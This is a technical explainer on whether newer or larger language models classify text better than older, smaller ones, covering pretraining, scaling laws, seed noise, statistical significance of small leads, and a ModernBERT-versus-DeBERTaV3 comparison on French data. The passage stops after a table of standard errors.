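# Do newer or larger language models classify text better than older, smaller ones?

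## What is being compared, and why newer and larger models are expected to win

Text classification means assigning a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters do this, as do systems that sort customer complaints by department or identify news reports of armed attacks. Since about 2018, developers have built most such systems by starting with a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, and adapting it to their categories.

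The developer has to choose which model to start from. The options range from models with about a hundred million parameters, some of them seven or eight years old, to models from 2026 with thousands of times as many. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training, and "size" here means how many of them a model has. The old models are still widely used. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) report in *Seq vs Seq* that BERT-base, which Google released in 2018, had 90 million downloads in March 2025.

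### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage of a model's training. It needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the right answers. The training program withholds some tokens (words or pieces of words), the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the true token slightly more probable. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of one in a hundred.

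In causal language modelling, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A single sentence supplies a prediction at every position, the last of which looks like this:

> The early bird catches the ____

In masked language modelling, the program hides a share of the tokens, known as the masking ratio, and the model predicts them from everything left standing on both sides. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use the same proverb as their illustration:

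> The ____ bird catches the ____

Here "bird" and "catches" help the model fill the first gap, although they come after it. However, the model learns only from predicting the hidden tokens, so it gets fewer predictions out of each sentence.

The two objectives go with two kinds of network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and update it using the vectors of other tokens, a step called attention. In an encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, each token's vector can draw on the text on both sides, while in a decoder, such as GPT or Llama, it can draw only on what came before. In the sentence "The service was wonderful, according to nobody", a decoder's vector for "wonderful" cannot reflect the word "nobody", whereas an encoder's can. Only the vectors at the end of the sentence can reflect all of it in a decoder. This gives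 some reason to expect encoders to classify better than decoders of the same size. But the two are seldom the same size, because most of the money and effort of recent years has gone into decoders, since they can generate text. The largest and newest models are therefore nearly all decoders.

### From a model to a label

The traditional method puts a small extra network, the classification layer, on top of the pretrained one. Xiao and Zhu write the whole system as

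Pr(label | text) = Classify(Encode(text)),

where the encoder turns the text into vectors and the layer turns the vectors into one probability per category. The category with the highest probability is the answer. At first the layer's parameters are random, so the developer trains the system further on labelled examples of the task. This is fine-tuning. It usually adjusts the pretrained parameters along with the new ones, though a developer can also freeze the former and train the layer alone. A decoder can carry a classification layer too, commonly on the vector of its last token.

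A decoder can also classify a text by generating the name of its category. The developer fine-tunes it on texts that are each followed by the correct category name. The design doesn't restrict the model to the permitted names, so someone has to decide how to handle any other answer.

Zero-shot prompting uses no training examples. The developer writes an instruction, for instance to choose among positive, negative and neutral, adds the restaurant comment "I love the food here. It's amazing!", and takes the model's continuation as the label. The model's parameters do not change. This is convenient when labelled texts are scarce, although the developer still needs some to check the answers. Comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one therefore rarely tests the models alone, because the fine-tuned model has also learned from thousands of labelled examples.

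### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label. It is easy to understand but can be misleading when one category is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 letters to a hospital are urgent and 95 are routine. Classifier A labels every letter routine. Classifier B finds 4 of the 5 urgent letters but also labels 6 routine ones urgent.

| | Accuracy | F1, urgent | F1, routine | Macro-F1 |
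|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Classifier B | 93% | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

F1 is a score for a single category. It combines precision (the share of letters labelled urgent that are urgent) with recall (the share of urgent letters that the classifier finds), and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct finds, FP false alarms and FN misses. For B on urgent letters that is 8 / (8 + 6 + 1), or 0.53. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories, so the five urgent letters count as much as the ninety-five routine ones. B scores higher than A on macro-F1 but lower on accuracy, even though A is useless.

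Macro-F1 has its own weakness on small datasets, where a single error can create a gap of five or six points between two models. If B had missed one more urgent letter, for example, its macro-F1 would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.69.

### The case for newer and larger models

Larger models are expected to classify text better partly because they predict text better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained decoders ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and computing power grew. With enough data, the loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. On books and Wikipedia, which differ from the web pages in the training set, the loss was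 higher by a roughly constant amount but also fell as the models grew. It is natural to suppose that a model that predicts many kinds of text better has also learned more of what a classifier needs.

Size is only one of the terms, however. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the results of more than 400 training runs with the formula

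L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. More parameters shrink the middle term and leave the last one alone. Hoffmann and colleagues drew the consequence and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. The newer model won and the larger one lost, so "newer" and "larger" need separate treatment.

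The case for newer models has grown stronger lately. The highest score on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks rose from about 145 in March 2025 to about 159 in March 2026, as successive releases set new records. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that pretraining loss is the quantity to watch to follow AI progress, and published the company's own figures. Cotra and Denain (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own program code, which is quite different from hospital letters.

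### Why a lower loss need not give better labels

Loss is an average over a broad collection of text, but a classification task may depend on a few distinctions that barely affect that average. A model can lower its loss by getting better at recipes, football reports and Python without getting better at telling one kind of contract clause from another. Specialised text also presents other difficulties. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (Rostam and Kertész, 2025) reviews 41 articles and names unusual vocabulary, unusual grammar and uneven category sizes as the recurring ones.

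Lower loss does not always bring predictably better task performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. The 39% somewhat understates how often scores improved, since it excludes noisy improvements and sudden jumps. Some trends were also missed because the range of losses was too narrow. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one group of models showed no trend, but a second group with a wider spread of losses did. A trend that appears only over a wide range is little help to a developer choosing between two models with similar losses.

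Those tasks are general benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) found a similar mixture for fine-tuned models. Performance followed a clean curve on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another, but much less clean curves on other tasks. The proposed explanation is that how clean the curve is depends on how close the task is to the pretraining objective and how many labelled examples there are. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) also found that encoders' fine-tuned scores can level off while their loss continues to fall.

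The choice of pretraining data probably weakens the link between loss and ability more than anything else. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in machine translation, extra pretraining data can make the final system worse when it matches the task poorly, and makes no noticeable difference when there are plenty of examples for fine-tuning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as their pretraining data are the same, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build their method on this result in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Two models from different companies almost never meet that condition. An encoder and a decoder don't have comparable losses to begin with, because filling gaps and continuing a text are different problems.

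Finally, newer models differ from older ones because their makers train them further after pretraining, to follow instructions and to reason. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that even when pretraining loss stays the same, scores on Epoch AI's index for reasoning models with downloadable weights rise about half as fast as scores at the frontier. This later training should help a model that is given its task in a prompt, but it is much less clear whether it helps one that is given a classification layer and trained on ten thousand labelled examples.

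### What changes along with age and size

An insurer that has sorted claims letters with a fine-tuned RoBERTa since 2020 might try prompting a 2026 decoder sixty times the size and find that the score is four points lower. That drop would be weak evidence that large models are bad at claims letters, because nearly everything else changed along with model size.

| What changes | How it can move the score by itself |
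|---|---|
| Age | A newer design may be better. Its pretraining text covers recent words and events, and may include test sets published earlier. |
| Size | More parameters lower the pretraining loss. |
| Training data | Data vary in amount, in quality and in closeness to the field of the task. |
| Objective | Masked and causal modelling train different skills, as does replaced token detection, in which the model spots words that a small helper model has swapped. The masking ratio matters too. |
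| Attention pattern | Tokens draw on both sides of the text or only on what came before. |
| Tuning effort | One model may get a long search for good training settings and the other the defaults. |
| Way of use | A classification layer, a generated label and a prompt use different amounts of labelled data. |

Tuning effort is the easiest item to overlook, and it can put small models in particular at a disadvantage. Lourie, Cho and colleagues pretrained many small decoders with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings would have about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. If both models get the same brief search, the smaller one will therefore tend to look worse than it is. These were pretraining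 runs on very small models, so the figures do not transfer directly to fine-tuning, but the same bias could arise there.

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models to isolate the effect of the objective. The models had 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters, and some were trained with the causal objective and others with the masked one, on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on each dataset with six learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) and five seeds (the random starting points of a run). Any difference in results between a masked and a causal model of the same size could therefore come only from the objective and the attention pattern that goes with it in pretraining.

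Even so, the answer depended on when training stopped. On sentence classification, the causal models were ahead for roughly the first 10,000 steps, but the masked ones had overtaken them by the end of training at 42,000 steps. A study that trained for a quarter as long would have reported the opposite result. Controlled comparisons also take a lot of compute. This project used 110,000 GPU hours, and its largest models had a billion parameters, far fewer than the models people usually call "large".

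A comparison of finished models tests them as their makers released them. It can include the largest and newest models, and it shows which one the insurer should use, but not why that model did better. When ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, appeared with better reported scores than the older DeBERTaV3, its makers had not disclosed the training data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah point out in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) that nobody could then tell whether the higher scores came from the new design or the data. Weller and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier comparisons between encoders and decoders, in which the models differed in size, architecture, training recipe and data all at once.

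### What "reliably better" would require

One model is reliably better than another at a given task if it scores higher on a measure that suits the task, the test texts were not used in tuning, the search for good settings was equally thorough for both models, and the margin is too large to attribute to chance.

A half-point lead in a paper that reports one run per model is weak evidence that the leading model is better. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 test texts right, the choice of texts alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 points either way. The uncertainty about the gap between two models is smaller when both fail on the same texts. Fine-tuning adds more uncertainty because scores vary between random seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is half a point and each model has five runs, the difference between the models' average scores is uncertain by about 0.7 points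 either way.

Newer or larger models can be called better in general only if their advantage recurs across tasks and across several pairs of models. Attributing that advantage to size or age also requires holding the other factors in the table constant. Results also vary by chance between pretraining runs, and repeating fine-tuning with different seeds does not capture this variation. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a 210-million-parameter model scored slightly higher on average than a 610-million-parameter one at labelling individual words. The difference was not statistically significant, and they attributed it to variation between pretraining runs. They had pretrained each configuration only once, as nearly everyone does, because a second run costs as much as the first.

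## Five sizes of BERT, each pretrained ten times

For *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT from scratch in five sizes, from Mini (about 11 million parameters) to Large (about 340 million), ten times per size with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each of these fifty models five times on each of three tasks, which produced fifty classifiers per size for each task. The tasks were MNLI, the entailment task; SST-2, in which the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative; and QQP, in which it decides whether two questions posted on Quora mean the same thing.

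The models differed only in size, with the same pretraining text, objective and number of steps. The search for fine-tuning settings covered the same nine combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples processed before each adjustment of the parameters). To save computing time, the team pretrained on passages of 128 tokens instead of Google's 512, and their Base and Large scored two to three points below Google's versions on MNLI.

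| | MNLI accuracy | QQP accuracy | SST-2 accuracy | MNLI labels that differ between two fine-tuning seeds | MNLI labels that differ between two pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 74.3% | 87.3% | 92.8% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Small | 76.7% | 88.7% | 93.9% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 78.9% | 89.5% | 94.2% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Base | 81.2% | 90.6% | 94.6% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Large | 83.8% | 91.0% | 94.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |

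Average accuracy rose with each increase in model size on all three tasks, but the size of the gain varied by task. Large beat Mini by 9.5 points on MNLI and by 2.0 on SST-2, where the step from Base to Large added only 0.2.

### Examples on which the larger model is worse

A larger model with a higher average could be at least as good on every example, or it could gain on many and lose on some. In a comparison of one Base and one Large on MNLI, only Large was right on 7% of examples, and only Base was right on 4.5%. But much of that 4.5% could be chance, because two copies of Base that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different labels on about 8% of examples, although their overall accuracies were only 0.1 points apart.

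Zhong and colleagues address this by scoring each example across many runs. They define the instance accuracy of a model size on an example as the probability that a model of that size labels it correctly, across all random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. If 40 of the 50 Base classifiers label an example correctly, its estimated instance accuracy for Base is 0.8. An example "decays" if its true instance accuracy is lower for the larger size than for the smaller one.

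The estimates are still noisy. Suppose Mini and Large both have a true instance accuracy of 0.6 on some example. In ten independent runs of each, Mini will beat Large by four or more about 5% of the time, and the example will seem to have decayed by at least 0.4. The researchers needed to know how many such false alarms to expect, and they estimated this by shuffling their own models:

1. For every example, subtract Mini's estimated instance accuracy from Large's, and count the share of examples where the result is −0.4 or lower. On MNLI this was 4.22%.
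2. Put five of the Minis and five of the Larges into group A, and the other five of each into group B. The two groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is chance. Count the share of examples where it is −0.4 or lower. This random baseline was 0.35%.
3. Subtract the second share from the first, which leaves 3.87%.

The result is a lower bound on the share of examples that truly decay. Consider an example on which Large is really at least as good as Mini. In the first step Large's advantage pushes the difference upwards, while in the second step each group contains half of the Larges and the advantage cancels out. The example is therefore at least as likely to fall below −0.4 in the shuffled comparison as in the real one, and on average it adds nothing to the result of the subtraction. Whatever is left must come from examples on which Large is worse. In symbols, for any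 threshold t,

true share of decaying examples ≥ E[observed share below t − baseline share below t],

where E is the average over random seeds. The researchers tried many thresholds and kept the one that gave the highest bound. Choosing it this way inflates the bound by roughly a tenth of its value at most, by their estimate.

Large is worse than Mini on at least about 4% of MNLI examples, even though it is almost ten points better overall. This estimate combines the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model into one unit, which leaves ten units per size. Treating all fifty classifiers of each size as independent gives 6%, but classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not independent. By the stricter ten-unit method, Large is worse than Base, the next size down, on at least 1.2% of examples and 2.6 points better overall. A developer who replaces a smaller model with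 a larger one will fix more errors than they introduce, but the new model may mislabel some texts that the old one labelled correctly.

### Wrong and disputed labels

The larger model may seem worse only because the labels are wrong. To check this, the first author labelled about a hundred examples per task by hand, without knowing which were decaying and which were ordinary. The decaying examples were extreme cases that Mini almost always got right and Large almost always got wrong. They made up 0.9% of MNLI.

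| | Correct label | Debatable | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, decaying | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| MNLI, other | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| QQP, decaying | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP, other | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| SST-2, decaying | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2, other | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |

Bad labels explain part of the effect. About a quarter of the decaying MNLI examples had a wrong or debatable label, compared with a tenth of the others. In one decaying example, the first sentence defines an interest rate as the price of borrowing, and the second defines it as the total amount borrowed. The official label is that the first entails the second, but BERT-Large's answer, which was counted as an error, is probably better.

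But most of the labels were right. For example, "He slowed" does entail "He stopped moving so quickly", and the Large classifiers nearly always missed it. The percentages are rough because each task had about fifty decaying examples, but the second author repeated the exercise and reached the same broad result. Neither author could find a pattern in the correctly labelled decaying examples, so a developer has no rule for predicting which texts a larger model will get wrong.

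### Noise from the random seed

The disagreement between fine-tuning seeds rose from 7.2% for Mini to 8.6% for Large, although Large makes far fewer errors. The researchers separated this noise from consistent error. If an example has instance accuracy a, its error rate can be written as

1 − a = (1 − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the consistent part of the error, which is large when models of that size get the example wrong whatever the seed. The second is the variance between seeds, which splits into a pretraining part and a fine-tuning part. Averaged over MNLI, the consistent part fell from 0.203 for Mini to 0.111 for Large and the pretraining part from 0.017 to 0.007, but the fine-tuning part rose from 0.036 to 0.043. Seed noise accounts for about 21% of Mini's error rate and 31% of Large's. Most developers download a single pretrained model, so the seed noise they encounter comes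 from fine-tuning.

These flips largely cancel out in the total, so the standard deviation of overall MNLI accuracy between runs was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. But MNLI has hundreds of thousands of training examples, and smaller tasks can be much less stable. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Pairs of runs gave the same label on 98.1% of SST-2 examples and 96% of QQP examples, but on only 71.8% for the SuperGLUE version of RTE, a small entailment task, and 67.6% for COPA, a small task about cause and effect. Average accuracy was 69.6% on that version of RTE and 84.0% on the GLUE version of the same task. Some of the SuperGLUE runs therefore probably failed to train at all, and a researcher with only one run would not know whether it was one of them.

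### The same question about newer models

Later work has mostly compared old and new versions of a model rather than small and large ones. It usually counts negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) used this measure to study updates of text classifiers. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), the update from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro by 2.1 points. But the newer model got 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that the older one had answered correctly wrong. This count uses only one answer per question from each model, and Zhong and colleagues showed that such counts are unreliable.

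Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters each), accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions answered reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, it rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse. Cacioli then shuffled the version labels to see how much change chance alone would produce. The reliable losses exceeded that level for Llama but not for Qwen. For the Llama pair, comparing one answer per question from each version missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

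The strongest evidence on recent models comes from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They put 900 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. This test produced almost no false alarms when the labels were shuffled. All three pairs of models showed both reliable gains and reliable losses on all three benchmarks. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 2.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the knowledge test SuperGPQA, but it did reliably better on 8.2% of questions and reliably worse on 5.0%. Xu and Wu had chosen benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, so these shares are probably higher than they would be on an easier test.

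Sometimes the newer model was worse overall. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on a test of following instructions exactly, but the gap shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored superficial differences in format. Format matters when classifying by prompting, because a program that accepts only five category names may reject a sensible answer in the wrong form.

None of these three studies isolates the effect of model size, and most of their tests are harder and broader than text classification. The pretrained models needed to repeat the BERT study more closely with decoders already exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended a family of decoders to ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes, and found that results were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

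### How much a one-point lead proves

Even without any seed noise, the choice of test texts leaves an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 texts uncertain by about 1.9 points either way. That margin is roughly twice the standard error, which for accuracy p on n texts is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A model that scores 90% on a sample of 1,000 texts has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points. If a second model scores 91% on a different sample of 1,000 texts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. The 95% interval for the one-point lead runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points, so the lead is almost no evidence about which model is better.

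Researchers normally test both models on the same texts, and this helps if they use it. Texts that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the share that only model A gets right and c the share that only model B gets right. A's lead is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

A given lead is stronger evidence that one model is better when there are fewer texts that only one of the two models classifies correctly. In each row below, A scores 91% and B 90% on the same 1,000 texts.

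| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 texts | 81 texts | 1.31 points | −1.6 to 3.6 |
| 30 texts | 20 texts | 0.71 points | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 13 texts | 3 texts | 0.40 points | 0.2 to 1.8 |

The first row shows the case where the models' errors are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. The third row would be convincing, but it requires two models that disagree on only 1.6% of texts, and two runs of the same RoBERTa disagreed more often than that on SST-2, an easy task. The middle row is more realistic. In that case, a one-point lead would need about 1,900 test texts to reach significance, compared with about 6,600 in an unpaired comparison.

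A paired test on one run of each model still doesn't account for seed noise, and another seed might have reversed the result. Averaging over several runs deals with both problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the gaps that can be detected between language models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison can detect a gap of about 11 points, a paired one about 8, and a paired one that also averages over repeated answers between 2 and 4. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers publish paired differences and their standard errors along with the scores. Few of the classification studies in the following sections do so.

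### A ranking that depends on the settings

*Clash of the models* (Jumle, 2026) shows how tuning can decide which model comes first. The models classified paragraphs from web pages about Swiss popular votes by "frame", the angle from which a paragraph presents an issue. The four frames were responsibility, human interest, conflict and economics. Jumle fine-tuned five encoders with every combination of four learning rates and three batch sizes, plus a fifth learning rate for DeBERTa, the newest and largest of them.

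| | Parameters | Best macro-F1 | Accuracy at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.75 | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 184 million | 0.72 | 78% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.72 | 75% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.70 | 77% |
| ALBERT | 12 million | 0.70 | 76% |

BERT, the oldest model, came first, but only at one setting. Its scores varied by 0.11 across the grid, and it did relatively poorly in more than half of the settings. DeBERTa had the best average and stayed fairly steady. A researcher who tried one or two common settings would probably have ranked DeBERTa above BERT, and that ranking would have been as well justified as putting BERT first.

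BERT's lead also comes mostly from a few paragraphs. The test set had 185, and only six belonged to the human-interest frame. Judging by the published precision and recall, BERT and DeBERTa each found four of the six, but BERT wrongly gave that label to one other paragraph and DeBERTa to three. Those two extra false positives account for most of the gap in macro-F1. The two models tied on accuracy, and with so few paragraphs the standard error of each accuracy is about 3 points.

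Jumle also seems to have picked each model's best setting, and the best of its six training epochs (passes through the training data), on the same 185 paragraphs used for the final scores. This favours models whose results vary more. The best of twelve scores is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above their average. If two models both averaged 0.68 over twelve settings, one with a standard deviation of 0.03 and the other 0.01, their best scores would be about 0.73 and 0.70, though neither model is better. Jumle does not report repeated runs at each setting, so part of BERT's spread may also be seed noise.

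The remedy is to choose settings on a separate set of labelled texts and then run the chosen setting with several seeds. This matters most for models that are sensitive to fine-tuning, which can include newer ones such as ModernBERT. It need not take long for models of this size. On one modest graphics processor, the whole search took 40 minutes for BERT and 135 minutes for DeBERTa.

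## ModernBERT against DeBERTaV3 on the same French text

DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT are encoders of similar size. Microsoft published DeBERTaV3 in November 2021. A group that included the companies Answer.AI and LightOn released ModernBERT in December 2024, using many techniques developed on large decoders. On GLUE, a standard set of English tasks, ModernBERT scored slightly higher than DeBERTaV3 in its base size and slightly lower in its large size. However, ModernBERT's developers took DeBERTaV3's scores from earlier papers and did not disclose their own training data. To compare the two designs on the same data, Antoun and colleagues trained a ModernBERT model on the text used to train an existing French DeBERTaV3.

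### How DeBERTaV3 gains accuracy

The first of DeBERTaV3's three main features is its attention. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score that sets how much one draws on the other. The score has to reflect word order somehow, or "dog bites man" would look the same as "man bites dog". BERT adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start, which mixes what the word is with where it stands. *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper behind the first version of the model, keeps the two apart and builds the score from three terms:

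score(i, j) = content(i) · content(j) + content(i) · position(i→j) + position(j→i) · content(j)

Each dot multiplies two vectors, after learned adjustments, to give one number that is high when they match. Position here means the distance and direction from one token to the other. The first term can link "not" with "good" wherever the two words appear, and the other terms can strengthen the link when "not" comes directly before "good". This way of scoring token pairs is called disentangled attention. A DeBERTa model trained on half as much text as RoBERTa-Large scored 0.9 points higher on MNLI.

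The second feature is replaced token detection, which Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, introduced as an alternative to masked language modelling. It trains two encoders together:

1. The training program hides about 15% of the tokens, as in masked modelling.
2. A small encoder, the generator, fills each gap with a token drawn from its own predicted probabilities. "The judge postponed the hearing" might become "The judge attended the hearing".
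3. A larger encoder, the discriminator, reads the altered sentence and estimates for every token whether it is original. Here the right answer is "replaced" for "attended" and "original" for the other four words. If the generator happens to restore the true word, that word counts as original.
4. The program adjusts the generator to predict hidden tokens better and the discriminator to sort tokens better. The generator gets no credit for fooling the discriminator.

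After pretraining, the developer throws the generator away and fine-tunes the discriminator. The combined loss is

L = L(generator) + λ · L(discriminator),

where the first part is the ordinary masked-modelling loss and the second is the same kind of loss for the discriminator's verdicts, summed over all tokens. Clark and colleagues set λ to about 50.

The discriminator learns from every position, not just the hidden ones. To measure how much this matters, Clark and colleagues trained intermediate models. BERT's own objective gave an average GLUE score of 82.2, and full replaced token detection gave 85.0. When the discriminator learned only from the hidden 15% of positions, the score dropped to 82.4. A masked model that had to predict the original token at every position reached 84.3. So most of the gain came from learning at every position, and relatively little came from switching to detecting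 replaced tokens.

The third feature repairs a side effect of the second. In ELECTRA the two encoders share their embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network. The generator's training draws words of similar meaning together, because they fit the same gaps. The discriminator's training pushes them apart, because it has to tell "postponed" from "delayed". He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, call this a tug-of-war. Giving each encoder its own embeddings ended the conflict but lowered MNLI accuracy from 88.8% to 88.3%, since the discriminator could no longer use what the generator had learned. Their solution, gradient-disentangled embedding sharing, is

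E(discriminator) = E(generator) + correction,

with the rule that the discriminator's errors can change only the correction. That raised accuracy to 89.3%.

### How ModernBERT gains speed

Most of ModernBERT's changes make it faster. Two of them, FlashAttention and unpadding, should not affect accuracy. FlashAttention computes attention with the same result as the ordinary method but uses a graphics processor's memory more efficiently. Unpadding removes the empty tokens that older encoders add to the shorter texts in a batch to make all the texts the same length. ModernBERT instead joins the texts into one long sequence and keeps attention from crossing the boundaries between them.

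Alternating attention could affect ModernBERT's performance. In every third layer each token can draw on the whole text, but in the other layers only on a window of 128 tokens around it. This saves much computation on long texts, because the number of token pairs in full attention grows with the square of the length. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) compared alternating attention with full attention in every layer and found the same performance on downstream tasks, even after 100 billion tokens of training.

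It is harder to say whether rotary positions were meant to improve speed or accuracy. The model rotates parts of each token's vector by angles that grow with the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Warner and colleagues chose this method because it had worked well in other language models, has fast software available, and makes it easy to extend a model to longer texts. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, while the older encoders usually stop at 512. The training objective is still masked modelling, but a few other changes do aim at accuracy, including a different activation function and a masking ratio of 30% instead of BERT's 15%.

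ModernBERT-base is much faster than DeBERTaV3-base. On a consumer graphics card, it processed 148,000 tokens a second when every text had 512 tokens, compared with 70,000 for DeBERTaV3. When the texts varied in length, as real ones do, ModernBERT processed 147,000 and DeBERTaV3 processed 35,000. ModernBERT also fitted almost seven times as many texts into memory at once. The original BERT was faster than both on texts of 512 tokens, at 180,000 tokens a second.

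### The French experiment

*CamemBERT 2.0* (2024) introduced two French encoders, one built like DeBERTaV3 and the other like RoBERTa. Three of its authors, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, then pretrained a base-size ModernBERT on the same corpus with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The corpus has 275 billion tokens, nearly all from web pages and the rest from research papers, theses and Wikipedia.

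However, the DeBERTaV3-type model trained on fewer tokens than the other two. It went through the corpus once, whereas ModernBERT trained on 1 trillion tokens, or between three and four passes, and the RoBERTa-type model trained on about as many tokens. This difference favoured ModernBERT, the newer design, over the DeBERTaV3-type model.

The researchers chose the best fine-tuning settings for each model and averaged its results over five random seeds at those settings. Three of the five tasks are classification. XNLI is a multilingual counterpart of MNLI, PAWS-X involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and CLS involves judging whether an Amazon review is favourable. The other two tasks are named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and question answering.

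| | RoBERTa type | DeBERTaV3 type | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, accuracy | 81.75 ± 0.62 | 84.82 ± 0.54 | 83.28 ± 0.34 |
| PAWS-X, accuracy | 92.00 ± 0.24 | 93.06 ± 0.45 | 92.79 ± 0.22 |
| CLS, accuracy | 95.07 ± 0.11 | 95.63 ± 0.16 | 95.18 ± 0.20 |
| Named entities, F1 | 91.99 ± 0.96 | 93.40 ± 0.62 | 92.03 ± 0.14 |
| Question answering, F1 | 80.39 ± 0.36 | 83.04 ± 0.19 | 81.34 ± 0.35 |

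The DeBERTaV3-type model came first on every task, but some leads could be seed noise. If the figures after ± are standard deviations between seeds, the standard error of the gap between two five-seed averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), which gives the following.

| | Lead of DeBERTaV3 type over ModernBERT | Standard error | Lead of ModernBERT over RoBERTa type | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 1.54 | 0.29 | 1.53 | 0.32 |
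| PAWS-X | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| CLS | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Named entities | 1.37 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Question answering | 1.70 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

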